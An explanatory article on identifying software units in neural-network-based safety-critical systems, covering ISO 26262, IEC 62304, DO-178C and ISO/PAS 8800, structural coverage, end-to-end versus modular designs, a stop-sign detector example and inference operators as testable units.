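# Identifying software units inside neural-network-based systems for safety analysis and testing

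## What a software unit is and why safety standards ask for one

A software unit is the smallest component of a software architecture that engineers can test on its own. It is typically a function, or a few functions that together do one job, such as turning a sensor voltage into a temperature. Safety standards organise much of software development around units. Developers specify each unit, write it, review it, test it alone, measure how much of its code the tests ran, and then integrate it with other units. ISO 26262 governs this work for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, IEC 62304 for medical-device software, and DO-178C for airborne software.

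Neural networks fit the scheme badly. Their behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and they are not already divided into parts with names and purposes. Whether a network has parts that could serve as units depends on what a unit is for.

Units are useful because nobody can test a whole program exhaustively. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) observe in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide for developers of airborne software, that the statistical quality methods which work for physical devices fail for software, and that any conclusion about a program's quality is risky unless testers have tried every possible input. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the principle underlying ISO 26262 as working with enough rigour to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level,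 rather than measuring the software's error rate directly. Of the 83 software methods they count in Part 6, the standard's volume on software, 34 concern the design, verification and testing of units.

### Three definitions

ISO 26262 defines a software unit as an "atomic level software component" of the architecture that "can be subjected to stand-alone testing", in the wording reproduced by Coders Kitchen, a blog on software testing. Stand-alone means that a full test needs no other part of the architecture. By contrast, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), the first edition of the standard's vocabulary, defines a hardware part as "hardware which cannot be subdivided". Software has no such natural limit, since a function divides into statements and a statement into machine instructions. The definition of a software unit therefore depends on whether a component can be tested on its own.

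IEC 62304 defines a unit more loosely, as a "software item that is not subdivided into other items", where an item is any identifiable part of a computer program. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device manufacturers, stresses that a unit is an item nobody has divided further, even if it could be divided. The manufacturer decides where to stop, so a unit may be a class or a whole package, and different branches of one architecture may stop at different depths. Testability becomes relevant later and only for some products. According to the institute, manufacturers may skip unit verification for software in safety class A, may rely on analysis of the source code in class B, and must run tests in class C.

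The two definitions are closer than they look, because Coders Kitchen reads "atomic" as a decision too. The architect stops dividing once the architecture is detailed enough to implement. On that reading, the ISO definition combines a decision with a check that the decision has to pass. The check makes the ISO definition more useful for a neural network, because anyone can decide to stop dividing a network at any point, so the decision alone establishes very little.

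DO-178C starts from requirements, and its nearest equivalent to a unit is a low-level requirement together with the code that implements it. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it without further information. Hayhurst and colleagues, writing about the predecessor standard DO-178B, give the example of a requirement to set x to twice the value of y, which programmers could implement as `2 * y`, `y + y` or `y / 0.5`. All three implement the same requirement, so the requirement identifies the unit.

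The Johner Institute reads IEC 62304 as not allowing an entirely retrospective description of units, in which a manufacturer builds the software first and divides it into units afterwards. This matters for neural networks because any division that engineers find inside a network after training is retrospective in this sense.

### The path of a unit through the V model

ISO 26262 arranges development as a V. The left arm runs down from the safety requirements through the architecture to the design of each unit, with the code at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through unit testing and integration testing to a check of the finished software against its safety requirements. Each step on the right checks the design step opposite it. The first edition of Part 6 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2011) sets out this order. The second edition (ISO, 2018) kept it, and ISO confirmed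 that edition in November 2024 while a revision was in development.

A small function from an imaginary braking system can make the trip:

```
def brake_request(obstacle_close, driver_braking):
    request = False
    if obstacle_close or driver_braking:
        request = True
    return request
```

The developers first specify that the unit returns True when an obstacle is close or the driver is braking, and False otherwise. A programmer implements it. Colleagues then review the code, either by formal inspection or in a walk-through, where the programmer leads them through it line by line. A tester calls the function on its own with inputs chosen from the requirement and checks each result against it. A tool records which elements of the code those tests ran. Finally, the team connects the function to the radar software and the brake controller and tests whether the right values pass between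 them.

Teams often get the size of the unit wrong. The Johner Institute describes manufacturers whose programmers test hundreds of individual methods while nobody tests the much larger units named in the architecture document, which violates IEC 62304. Coders Kitchen warns against making units too small. Each unit needs a specification and test evidence, so more units mean more paperwork. The requirements for very small units are also so close to the code that the tests end up checking the implementation against itself. Declaring each neuron of a large network a software unit would create these problems for millions of units.

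### Statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal elements that a set of tests has exercised. Three measures of it recur in the standards, and the braking function is long enough to show how they differ.

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. One test with an obstacle close and the driver's foot off the pedal is enough here, because the program enters the `if` and runs all the lines. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition is false, because an if-statement has two branches even without an `else`, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) notes. So the tester adds a case with no obstacle and no braking.

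Those two tests would still pass, with full branch coverage, if the programmer had forgotten the driver and written `if obstacle_close:`. The car would then ignore the brake pedal. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, would expose this error because it requires tests which show that each condition independently affects the decision. The tester needs a third case, with no obstacle and the driver braking. Comparing this case with the all-false case isolates the effect of the pedal, and comparing the first test with the all-false case isolates the effect of the obstacle.

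| Tests, as (obstacle close, driver braking) | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True, False) | complete | incomplete | incomplete |
| (True, False), (False, False) | complete | complete | incomplete |
| (True, False), (False, False), (False, True) | complete | complete | complete |

MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n separate conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025), from a vendor of testing tools, gives an example with six conditions, where seven tests can replace 64. Hayhurst and colleagues report that real avionics code contains decisions with more than 36 conditions. Trying all the combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. DO-178C therefore requires more thorough coverage for more critical software. It requires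 statement coverage at levels A to C, decision coverage (the same as branch coverage in this context) at levels A and B, and MC/DC only at level A, the most critical.

Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure of testing rather than a way of testing, and that the tests themselves must come from the requirements. A tester who derives tests from the code will tend to accept whatever the code outputs as the right answer. Coverage is useful because it catches what requirements-based tests miss on their own. If every requirement has passed its tests and some code has still never run, then either a requirement or a test is missing, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for. This reasoning depends on a link between code structure and function, which also matters for proposals to count active neurons instead of executed branches.

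### ASIL and the safety case

In ISO 26262, the required rigour depends on the hazard. Engineers list the ways a malfunction could cause harm and rate each by how severe the injury would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). In an airbag example from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), one hazard is deployment without a crash. The safety goal is that the airbag deploys only when a crash requires it, and the design might use two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits that must both close. The goal takes the ASIL of the hazard, and the requirements derived from it inherit that level, normally all the way down to the units. For each ASIL, the tables in Part 6 mark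 each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither.

All this work supports a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262 requires one, as *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) notes. ISO's guideline names three elements, the requirements, the argument and the evidence, and warns that developers often neglect the argument and produce many test reports without explaining what they prove. For the braking function, the argument would run from a hazard (the car does not slow when the driver brakes) to a safety goal, to a software requirement, to the unit that implements the requirement, and to the test results for that unit. The unit is the first item in this chain that can be run. Without units, a team can still test the complete system, but it cannot link a particular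 requirement to the specific piece of software that meets it.

### Four conditions for a unit

Taken together, the definitions and the process yield four conditions that a piece of software has to meet before it can do the job of a unit:

1. It has a requirement of its own.
2. It has a defined interface, meaning that engineers know which values go in and come out, what they mean and what range they may take.
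3. Engineers can run it alone.
4. It keeps its identity from one version of the software to the next.

The first two conditions come from ISO's definition of an architecture, which describes building blocks with boundaries, interfaces and requirements allocated to them. For IEC 62304, the Johner Institute adds that an interface description should cover what happens when the inputs are wrong. The third condition is ISO's definition of a unit.

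The fourth appears in none of the three definitions, and an assessor could dispute it. The case for it comes from change management. ISO defines a baseline as an approved version of a product that serves as the basis for later changes. When developers change one unit, they retest that unit and its surroundings and keep the existing evidence for everything else. They can do this only if the units of the new version correspond to those of the old one. If the braking function had no recognisable successor in the next release, developers could not reuse last year's test report for it.

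Ordinary code meets these conditions so easily that people rarely state them. For example, `brake_request` has a one-sentence requirement, and its two inputs and its output are each True or False. It can run without a car, and it remains the same function after an update to the radar software.

### Networks, layers and weights

A neural network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common simple choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (The name abbreviates "rectified linear unit", an older use of the word that has nothing to do with software units.) With n inputs, the neuron computes

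a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The weights, which engineers usually take to include the biases, determine what the network computes. Developers choose the number and size of the layers and start with roughly random weights. They then run a training program that compares the network's outputs with the correct ones over many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In use, a separate program, the inference code, reads the trained weights and computes the network's outputs. Many networks have a shared set of early layers, called the backbone, followed by several groups of layers, called heads, that each produce one output. A camera network might have a backbone that processes the image, one head that finds pedestrians and another that finds lane markings.

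A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons in the middle and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The weights into h₁ are 1 and −1, those into h₂ are −1 and 1, both weights into the output are 1, and all the biases are zero. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0 and y is 0.5. If we swap the inputs, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.5 and y is still 0.5. At most one of the two neurons is above zero, and the output always equals |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between the inputs. An engineer could use this network to check whether two redundant sensors agree.

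### Where are the units?

The whole network is the obvious candidate for a software unit. It has a requirement (output the distance between x₁ and x₂) and an interface with known ranges, and it can run alone. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in the car industry, assumes that a deep network counts as one software unit and finds that code inspection and structural coverage then need special treatment. This is manageable for three neurons, but in a network that turns camera images into steering commands, the single unit is the entire driving function. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that the standard guards against this by restricting the size of components and asking for each to be cohesive.

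Many of the usual checks don't work even on a network of moderate size. Salay and colleagues judged about 40 per cent of the unit-level techniques in ISO 26262 inapplicable to ML components, whose function a trained model implements. In the later report, Salay and Czarnecki separated two causes, a missing specification and an uninterpretable implementation, by scoring whether each recommended method could still work. When only the implementation was uninterpretable, 97 per cent of the testing methods remained usable, weighted by strength of recommendation, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods such as inspection did. When only the specification was missing, about half of each remained usable. The scores rest on yes-or-no judgements about each method, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The pattern is plausible, though, because a tester can run a network without understanding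 it, while a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading its weights. The missing specification may be the harder problem, since nobody can write down in full what counts as a pedestrian.

The other extreme is the single neuron. In the small network this looks promising, because h₁ has an evident meaning: how far x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if it does not. But consider a second network with the same layout and different weights:

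g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1)

g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = g₁ + 2g₂ − 1

For inputs between 0 and 1, this also gives exactly |x₁ − x₂|, so no test of inputs and outputs within that range could tell the two networks apart. But g₁ is never negative before the ReLU, so it outputs x₁ − x₂ + 1, and the requirement that fitted h₁ does not fit it. If training produced the first network in March and the second in June, the test evidence for h₁ would not apply to any unit in the June network. The candidate unit therefore fails the fourth condition, even though the function is the same after the update.

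Salay and colleagues make this argument in general form. Training can produce networks that behave alike but differ widely in structure, so any units extracted from the trained model may change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. They add that the layers are closer to a generic execution layer than to an architecture in the standard's sense, because training implements the function. They conclude that the unit level no longer exists in a system trained end to end, from raw sensor data to steering command, and they recommend confining machine learning to individual components within a programmed architecture. They argue from how training works and did not test how much real networks change, and "arbitrarily" may overstate it. Later standards for machine learning have not settled the question, because a team still has to choose what to specify and what to test. Layers,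 backbones, heads and groups of neurons that tend to act together lie between the whole network and the single neuron, and nobody has written requirements for most of them.

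## Deciding where the neural network ends and the rest of the system begins

Before engineers divide a trained network, they have to decide how much of the system to put inside it. They usually decide this before training starts, and it determines which pieces of software they can test separately. This matters under ISO 26262 because, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out, the standard requires evidence for software components as well as for the whole vehicle.

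The developers of a car that has to stop at stop signs could train a single end-to-end network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. A unit test of that network tests how it drives. For example, a tester can replay a recorded approach to a junction and check whether the network brakes. If it doesn't, the test cannot show whether the network missed the sign, misjudged the distance, or got both right and still produced the wrong command. Integration testing covers the connections to the camera and the brakes. It also covers a large part of the driving, because every steering command changes the next camera image, and recorded footage doesn't include those changes.

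The developers could instead train a network only to find signs and write ordinary code for everything else. Testers can then check the network against images that people have labelled, and test the braking code with invented sign positions, without running the network. Integration tests check whether positions reach the braking code in the expected coordinates, how old they are on arrival, and whether the code copes when the network misses a sign in one frame and finds it in the next.

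Or they could train several networks, perhaps one that finds road users, one that predicts where they will go and one that proposes a path, and define the values that pass between them. Each network then has its own requirement, labelled data and unit tests, but more of the risk moves to integration. A prediction network trained on hand-labelled positions may pass its unit tests but do badly in the car, where it receives the detector's slightly wrong positions. Salay and colleagues cite faults from such interactions between linked ML components as a reason to require specialised debugging techniques. An explicit interface also discards information. If the detector passes on only a position and a speed, the prediction network cannot use the fact that a pedestrian is looking at a phone. End-to-end training is attractive partly because it avoids this loss.

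### The argument against end-to-end networks

Salay and colleagues claim that the unit level disappears in an end-to-end system, even if somebody has managed to interpret the network's structure. Their claim combines two points. The first is that a team can develop a conventional unit independently of the architecture around it, whereas end-to-end training produces all of a network's internal structure at once. The second is that this structure may not be stable under retraining, as described earlier. If experiments showed the same parts reappearing after every retraining, they would refute the point about stability but not the point about independence, because nobody would have developed those parts separately or written their requirements in advance.

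A hierarchy of components helps human assessors, who understand a complex system by examining it piece by piece. It also helps formal methods, which can prove properties of the whole system by combining results about its components. According to work by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, an end-to-end network needs exponentially more training data than a programmed architecture in some cases, but it is unclear how often this applies to driving.

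They acknowledge that their recommendation to confine machine learning to components still allows an architecture with one enormous component, which is effectively end-to-end. The standard limits component size, but this limit is hard to apply because an assessor cannot easily tell how complex a network's function is.

The figure of 40 per cent given earlier for inapplicable techniques comes from the same paper. Salay and colleagues count 75 software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, 34 for units and 41 for the architecture. (The total of 83 given earlier comes from the later report by Salay and Czarnecki.) They sorted the 34 unit techniques by how well they transfer to an ML component. Techniques that don't depend on how the component works inside, such as testing boundary values, transfer unchanged. So does fault injection, in which a tester breaks connections or alters weights at random.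 Walk-throughs need adapting because a reviewer can't follow a network line by line. About 40 per cent of the 34, including the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, have no counterpart in a trained model.

Salay and colleagues assumed a favourable case, in which machine learning stays at unit level and programmed code connects the components, so the 41 architectural techniques still have something to apply to. In an end-to-end car, many of those techniques would also have nothing to apply to. Even in the favourable case, most of the highly recommended techniques that transfer directly belong to the lower ASILs, where they matter least.

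Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, cite a more optimistic figure from the same line of work: 70 per cent of the highly recommended unit techniques transfer directly or after adaptation. But they object that the analysis does not cover how effective those techniques are against the new faults that machine learning introduces. This omission seems more important than the exact percentage. A tester can run a boundary-value test on a pedestrian detector, but it isn't clear what the boundary values of an image are.

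### Treating the network as one unit

If the network is one part of a programmed software system, the simplest policy is to call the whole network a unit and adapt the methods to it. *Safely Entering the Deep* reports on a Swedish project, involving Volvo and several engineering firms, that studied this question through a literature review, six workshops and a survey. Workshop participants asked whether a deep network is a software unit or a software component, but they did not settle the question. The distinction matters because a component can contain several units, so an assessor may ask a team that calls its network a component to identify the units within it.

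The participants also wondered whether they could treat misclassifications like hardware failures, for which ISO 26262 sets target rates. The comparison is partly reasonable, since people expect a network to be wrong some of the time. But hardware wears out at random, while a network normally makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image. A low average failure rate does little to show that the system is safe if the failures all occur at one type of junction.

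The literature review offered little help in choosing the boundary. It started from 14 papers and grew to 64 by following references and citations. None of the solutions proposed in these papers addressed how to specify requirements or how to integrate learned and conventional components, and a choice of boundary has to solve both problems. The survey reached 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017. Of these, 29 agreed that their organisation regards verifying ML-based features as particularly difficult, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared. The project recruited respondents through its own contacts and LinkedIn, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning. Their answers are decent evidence of what worried safety engineers at the time, but they cannot determine how a network should be classified.

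In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) assumed that the network is a unit and investigated what would have to change. They started from the 27 unit-level methods that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D. According to Salay and colleagues, seven of these needed adaptation: semi-formal notations, semi-formal verification, inspection, static code analysis, back-to-back comparison, branch coverage and MC/DC. Two functional safety experts commented on the list in writing and then gave separate interviews of 48 and 30 minutes.

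Both experts wanted requirements to apply to the network's training process and design instead of its individual connections. They also wanted tests of how strongly the output reacts to small disturbances in the input, and test cases for detecting inputs outside the training domain. These suggestions are sensible, but the sample is very small and the results are not fully consistent. The list of adaptations records branch coverage and MC/DC as covered by current tools, while the discussion calls a network's branch coverage irrelevant. Both can be true if the tools measure the code that runs the network and ignore the weights, in which case perfect coverage would be almost no evidence about the learned function.

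Radlak and colleagues reject this approach because they think work on a learned component has to start much earlier, with the item (the vehicle-level system or function to which ISO 26262 applies). Their process runs from the concept phase through software development to monitoring after production starts, and it attaches ML activities, such as setting dataset requirements, to documents the standard already requires. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a team can follow this whole process and still test the finished network as one unit at the bottom of the V. The main benefit is that developers define the complete function and its environment before they settle the details of the network. The proposal leaves out end-to-end networks, which are the hardest case.

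### Changing the standard instead of the design

Salay and colleagues want the design to fit the standard, but an obvious reply is that the standard should change instead. ISO 26262 dates from a time when people wrote all the software in cars. If end-to-end networks turn out to drive more safely than modular systems, excluding them for lack of units would preserve a documentation scheme but could lead to more deaths.

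Several of the critics accept some version of this. Salay and colleagues propose that the standard state the intent of each technique instead of its details. For example, it would require accepted ways of making an implementation clear and drop the specific rule about variable names. *Safely Entering the Deep* predicts that closing the gap will take new standards, not just incremental updates. Radlak and colleagues prefer to extend ISO 26262, since a separate standard would take a long time to negotiate and might contradict the existing ones.

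Rewriting a standard's requirements around their intent works well for variable names but less well for units. Unit testing is meant to find a fault close to its cause and to show that a particular piece of software meets a particular requirement. Even if a new standard accepts results on a hundred thousand test images as evidence about a network, an engineer can't tell from bad results which part of the network to repair. The possibility of rewriting standards is therefore a good argument against banning end-to-end designs, but it does not show that a team loses nothing by adopting one.

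### Where the current documents draw the boundary

ISO took a middle course with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification from December 2024. It tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, in which the software runs as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible for such a varied and fast-changing technology, so the specification focuses on how each project can build its own assurance argument.

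*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that under ISO/PAS 8800, a vehicle function or any element of it counts as an AI system if it uses at least one AI model. The system consists of AI components, each of which may be a model, such as a trained network with its weights, or software that prepares the model's input or processes its output. Where the network ends therefore also determines which standard applies to a component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and its models, while components that are not models stay under ISO 26262 even when they are inside the AI system.

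The rules for testing resemble the older definition of a unit. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists requirements to test both the AI components "that can be tested stand-alone" and the integrated AI system. Developers must also plan the steps for combining components into larger ones. The listed rules do not require developers to make components testable by dividing a model into parts. ISO discusses that possibility only in Annex F, which has about three pages on identifying software units within neural-network-based systems. The annex is informative, so it contains advice but no requirements. The ISO draft of August 2024 also had a subsection on identifying units in its annex on design measures.

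ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates and other targets, and have assigned these to the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no such breakdown exists for level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and the driver takes over on request. The problem is worse in an end-to-end design, where the AI component does nearly all the driving. It therefore receives nearly the whole vehicle-level target, with few smaller targets that a team could test separately.

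Other documents put the boundary in similar places. In aviation, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting ARP6983/ED-324. The draft's basic element is the ML constituent, a bounded set of hardware and software items that includes at least one trained model. Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, the German automotive industry association's scheme for assessing how carmakers and their suppliers develop software, came out in 2023. It added processes for ML requirements, architecture, training, model testing and data management. These run alongside the ordinary processes for designing and verifying software units, and the tested model then goes into software integration.

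IEC 62304 has no separate category for trained models. The Johner Institute finds nothing in the standard that prevents a manufacturer from declaring the whole trained network a single software unit.

| Document | Boundary | Division inside the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI system, made of AI components, some of which are AI models | Not required; advice in an informative annex | Published December 2024; due for revision |
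| ARP6983/ED-324 | ML constituent, containing one or more models | Not required | Draft |
| Automotive SPICE 4.0 | ML-based software element with its own processes | Not required | Published 2023 |
| IEC 62304 | Software item or unit that the manufacturer chooses | Not required | 2006 edition, amended 2015 |

The position of ISO/PAS 8800 may change, because ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists it at stage 90.92, which means it is to be revised. For now, these documents do not require developers to divide a network, so an assessor who wants a division cannot cite them to demand one.

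### A stop-sign detector

In a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to road-sign detection in an automated vehicle. He describes the AI system as performing three functions. The first, pre-processing, adjusts the brightness of camera images, removes noise and resizes them. It may also reject images that are too dark or come from a damaged camera, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The second function draws a box around each object, and the third classifies the contents of each box by type of sign.

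The pre-processing makes a good unit. It can be ordinary software, and its rejection rule lets the network's developers assume a minimum image quality. A tester can check the rule with a few dark or damaged pictures.

Hawkins selects YOLO ("you only look once"), a type of network that produces boxes and labels together in a single pass. It has no separate classifier for the contents of each box, so a tester can't run the labelling alone. Although drawing boxes and labelling them are two of the design's three functions, they form one piece of software, which leaves two pieces that a tester can run separately.

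The safety requirements end at the same boundary. When a stop sign stands on the planned path within 80 metres, the network must detect it correctly in 95 per cent of frames and must place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Under a further requirement on false alarms, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where no sign exists. This could mean that at least 99 per cent of such frames must be free of false detections, or that the network must never report an absent sign with more than 99 per cent confidence. A tester needs to know which meaning is intended before writing the pass criterion.

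Engineers derive the figure of 95 per cent from an analysis of the whole vehicle. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then consider the braking distance, the camera's frame rate and the number of detections that the decision software needs before it acts. Missing a sign in one frame does no harm if the network detects it in the next. If misses were independent, a network with a 5 per cent miss rate would miss a sign in three consecutive frames about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³ = 0.000125). But low sun that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The network can therefore pass its unit test while the car misses too many signs, and only integration tests on continuous video would reveal this.

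The network also outputs boxes in pixels, so a tester cannot check it directly against a requirement in metres. Hawkins translates the three requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of signs the network finds, the share of its detections that are right and how closely its boxes match the true ones. He says that developers must justify the threshold against the original requirements. A detector can meet the threshold and still miss a requirement. For example, a detector that finds the stop sign in 90 frames out of 100, with accurate boxes and no false alarms, has an average precision of 0.90 for stop signs and passes. If the sign was on the planned path and within 80 metres in all 100 frames, the detector has missed the requirement of 95 per cent. A combined score also doesn't show whether wrong boxes or wrong labels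 caused a failure.

Other parts of the example favour treating the network as a single unit. The developers start from a network built for an autonomous truck and train many different candidates from it. They keep those that meet the requirements and choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false alarms. People outside the development team then assemble the verification images, with extra cases of fog, poor light and partly hidden signs. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. None of this requires the candidates to have similar internal structures. If the unit is the whole network, the next release could contain a very different network and still count as the same unit. The team could reuse the requirement, the interface and the test images, but would have to run the tests again.

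### A conventional safety stack beside an end-to-end network

Some developers of driving systems use end-to-end networks with conventional software alongside them. NVIDIA's January 2026 description of its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA includes two stacks, or full sets of software from sensing to control. An end-to-end AI stack drives the car, while a classical safety stack runs in parallel to provide redundancy and guardrails. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which help validate a planned path on board. Both companies are describing their own products, and outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how often the checks intervene or what they miss.

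The idea predates these systems. *Safely Entering the Deep* discusses a proposal by Heckemann and colleagues for a safety cage, an independent mechanism that monitors the sensor input and triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop, when the car is about to enter a hazardous state. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a safety requirement between independent elements, so under this proposal the complex driving function needs only ordinary quality management and the much simpler cage carries the higher ASIL. Salay and colleagues make a related suggestion to define a set of known safe behaviours and let the ML component select only from those.

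With this arrangement, the most important boundary for the safety case becomes the path that the network proposes, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. An engineer can write a requirement for the software that checks the path, for example that the car must always be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. A tester can check that software with invented paths and obstacles. The team can retrain the network every month without invalidating those unit tests. The safety case therefore depends less on finding units inside the network, which nobody has done.

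How much the checking software helps depends on where it gets its information. If it reads obstacle positions from the end-to-end network, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. If it has its own perception, that will often include another network, and the team must draw a boundary around that one too, although its task is narrower. Participants in the Swedish workshops imagined a different check, a cage that recognises inputs unlike the training data and switches to a fallback that uses no machine learning. The cage needs no list of obstacles, but it would not catch a mistake on an image similar to the training data.

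A check can also enforce only the requirements written for it. In the car that has to stop at stop signs, a rule about stopping distance would prevent a collision with the vehicle ahead, but it would still let the car drive through a stop sign at an empty junction unless the checking software could itself detect stop signs.

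## Separating the inference code from the trained weights

A team can always separate a network's inference code from its weights, wherever it draws the boundary around the network. Engineers can do this without understanding anything the network has learned. They can also plan the separation before training starts, which avoids the Johner Institute's objection to units that manufacturers identify only after building the software.

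### Operators as units

The inference code divides further into operators, the basic calculations that networks repeat many times. One of them is the dense layer, in which every neuron receives every input. For output i, it computes

yᵢ = bᵢ + wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ,

and the activation function follows as a separate operator. Another is convolution, which moves a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and takes a weighted sum at each position. For a 3×3 kernel w, the output at row r and column c is

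y[r, c] = Σᵤ Σᵥ w[u, v] · x[r + u, c + v],

where rows and columns count from zero and u and v run from 0 to 2. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the software company Daedalean, implement this formula in a few lines of C. Their input is a 4×4 image and their output is 2×2, because the kernel fits into only two positions in each direction. ReLU and pooling are simpler and have no weights. (Pooling typically keeps the largest value in each small block of the image.)

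These formulas can serve as unit specifications. The small network for comparing two sensors needs only the dense layer and ReLU. The first call to the dense function turns the readings 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.5 and −0.5, ReLU replaces the −0.5 with 0, and a second dense call adds the results to get 0.5. The other version of that network, with the neurons g₁ and g₂, uses the same functions with different numbers. A test report for the dense function therefore stays valid after retraining, unlike the one for the neuron h₁.

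The number of operators is also manageable. Cima and colleagues describe a small handwritten-digit recognition network with 11 steps but only six kinds of operator. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counted 193 operators in all of ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, a file format for moving trained networks between tools. An ONNX file already separates code from data. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes the file as containing a series of nodes, each naming an operator, and a separate set of numerical values.

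Operators therefore easily meet the four conditions for a unit, but their requirements concern only arithmetic. A requirement to detect stop signs within 80 metres traces equally to every operator in the network, so an assessor who follows it down to the units learns nothing about how the software detects signs.

### Testing an operator

| Test | Dense layer | Convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values | Weights that all differ, and a bias other than zero | A kernel whose weights all differ, and bright pixels at the image border |
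| Shape | Number of inputs matches the weights; wrong sizes cause an error | Output size for each kernel size, step size and treatment of the border |
| Tolerance | Long sums of large and small numbers | The same, for each algorithm the library may choose |
| Overflow | Largest inputs and weights, all with the same sign | The same, summed over all colour channels |
| Timing | Largest layer in the network | Largest image and largest number of kernels |

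Testers need to choose the reference values carefully. For example, a test could use a 4×4 image that is 0 everywhere except for a 1 in the third row and third column, and a 3×3 kernel with the numbers 1 to 9 in reading order. The correct output is 9 and 8 in the first row, then 6 and 5 in the second. Mathematicians usually define convolution with the kernel turned by 180 degrees, and a programmer who followed their definition would get 1, 2, 4 and 5. A kernel of nine equal weights would give the same output under both definitions, so the test would miss this mistake.

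The test also needs a tolerance, because computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Two correct implementations can therefore disagree slightly. If the tolerance is too wide, though, the test will miss real faults. With a tolerance of 0.01, the test would not detect that the code had left out a bias of 0.005.

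Overflow mostly affects networks that use integers. The product of two 8-bit integers can reach 16,384, so adding two such products can exceed 32,767, the largest number a 16-bit sum can hold. A 32-bit sum can hold 131,071 products of that size.

Operators make particularly good units for testing timing. ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace research centre ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse, generates C code for trained networks from one template per type of layer. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper bound on the running time of each layer in an image network with the GoogLeNet design. The bounds add up to 29 billion processor cycles, and two convolutions account for 83 per cent of the total, so an engineer who has to speed up this network can start with those two.

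The extension distributes the layers over several processor cores and leaves each layer's generated code unchanged. On four cores, the bound for the whole network fell by only 8 per cent, because the two slow convolutions still run one after the other. Integration can also change a unit's timing. When the team ran the code on a real four-core chip, the step that loads the input took 3.3 million cycles, compared with just under 1 million on a single core, because memory reads from the different cores interfered with each other. The extension also adds operators for passing data between cores, which are new units absent from the trained network. As of March 2026, ACETONE handles feed-forward networks, which have no loops, and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues aim at small and medium-sized ones.

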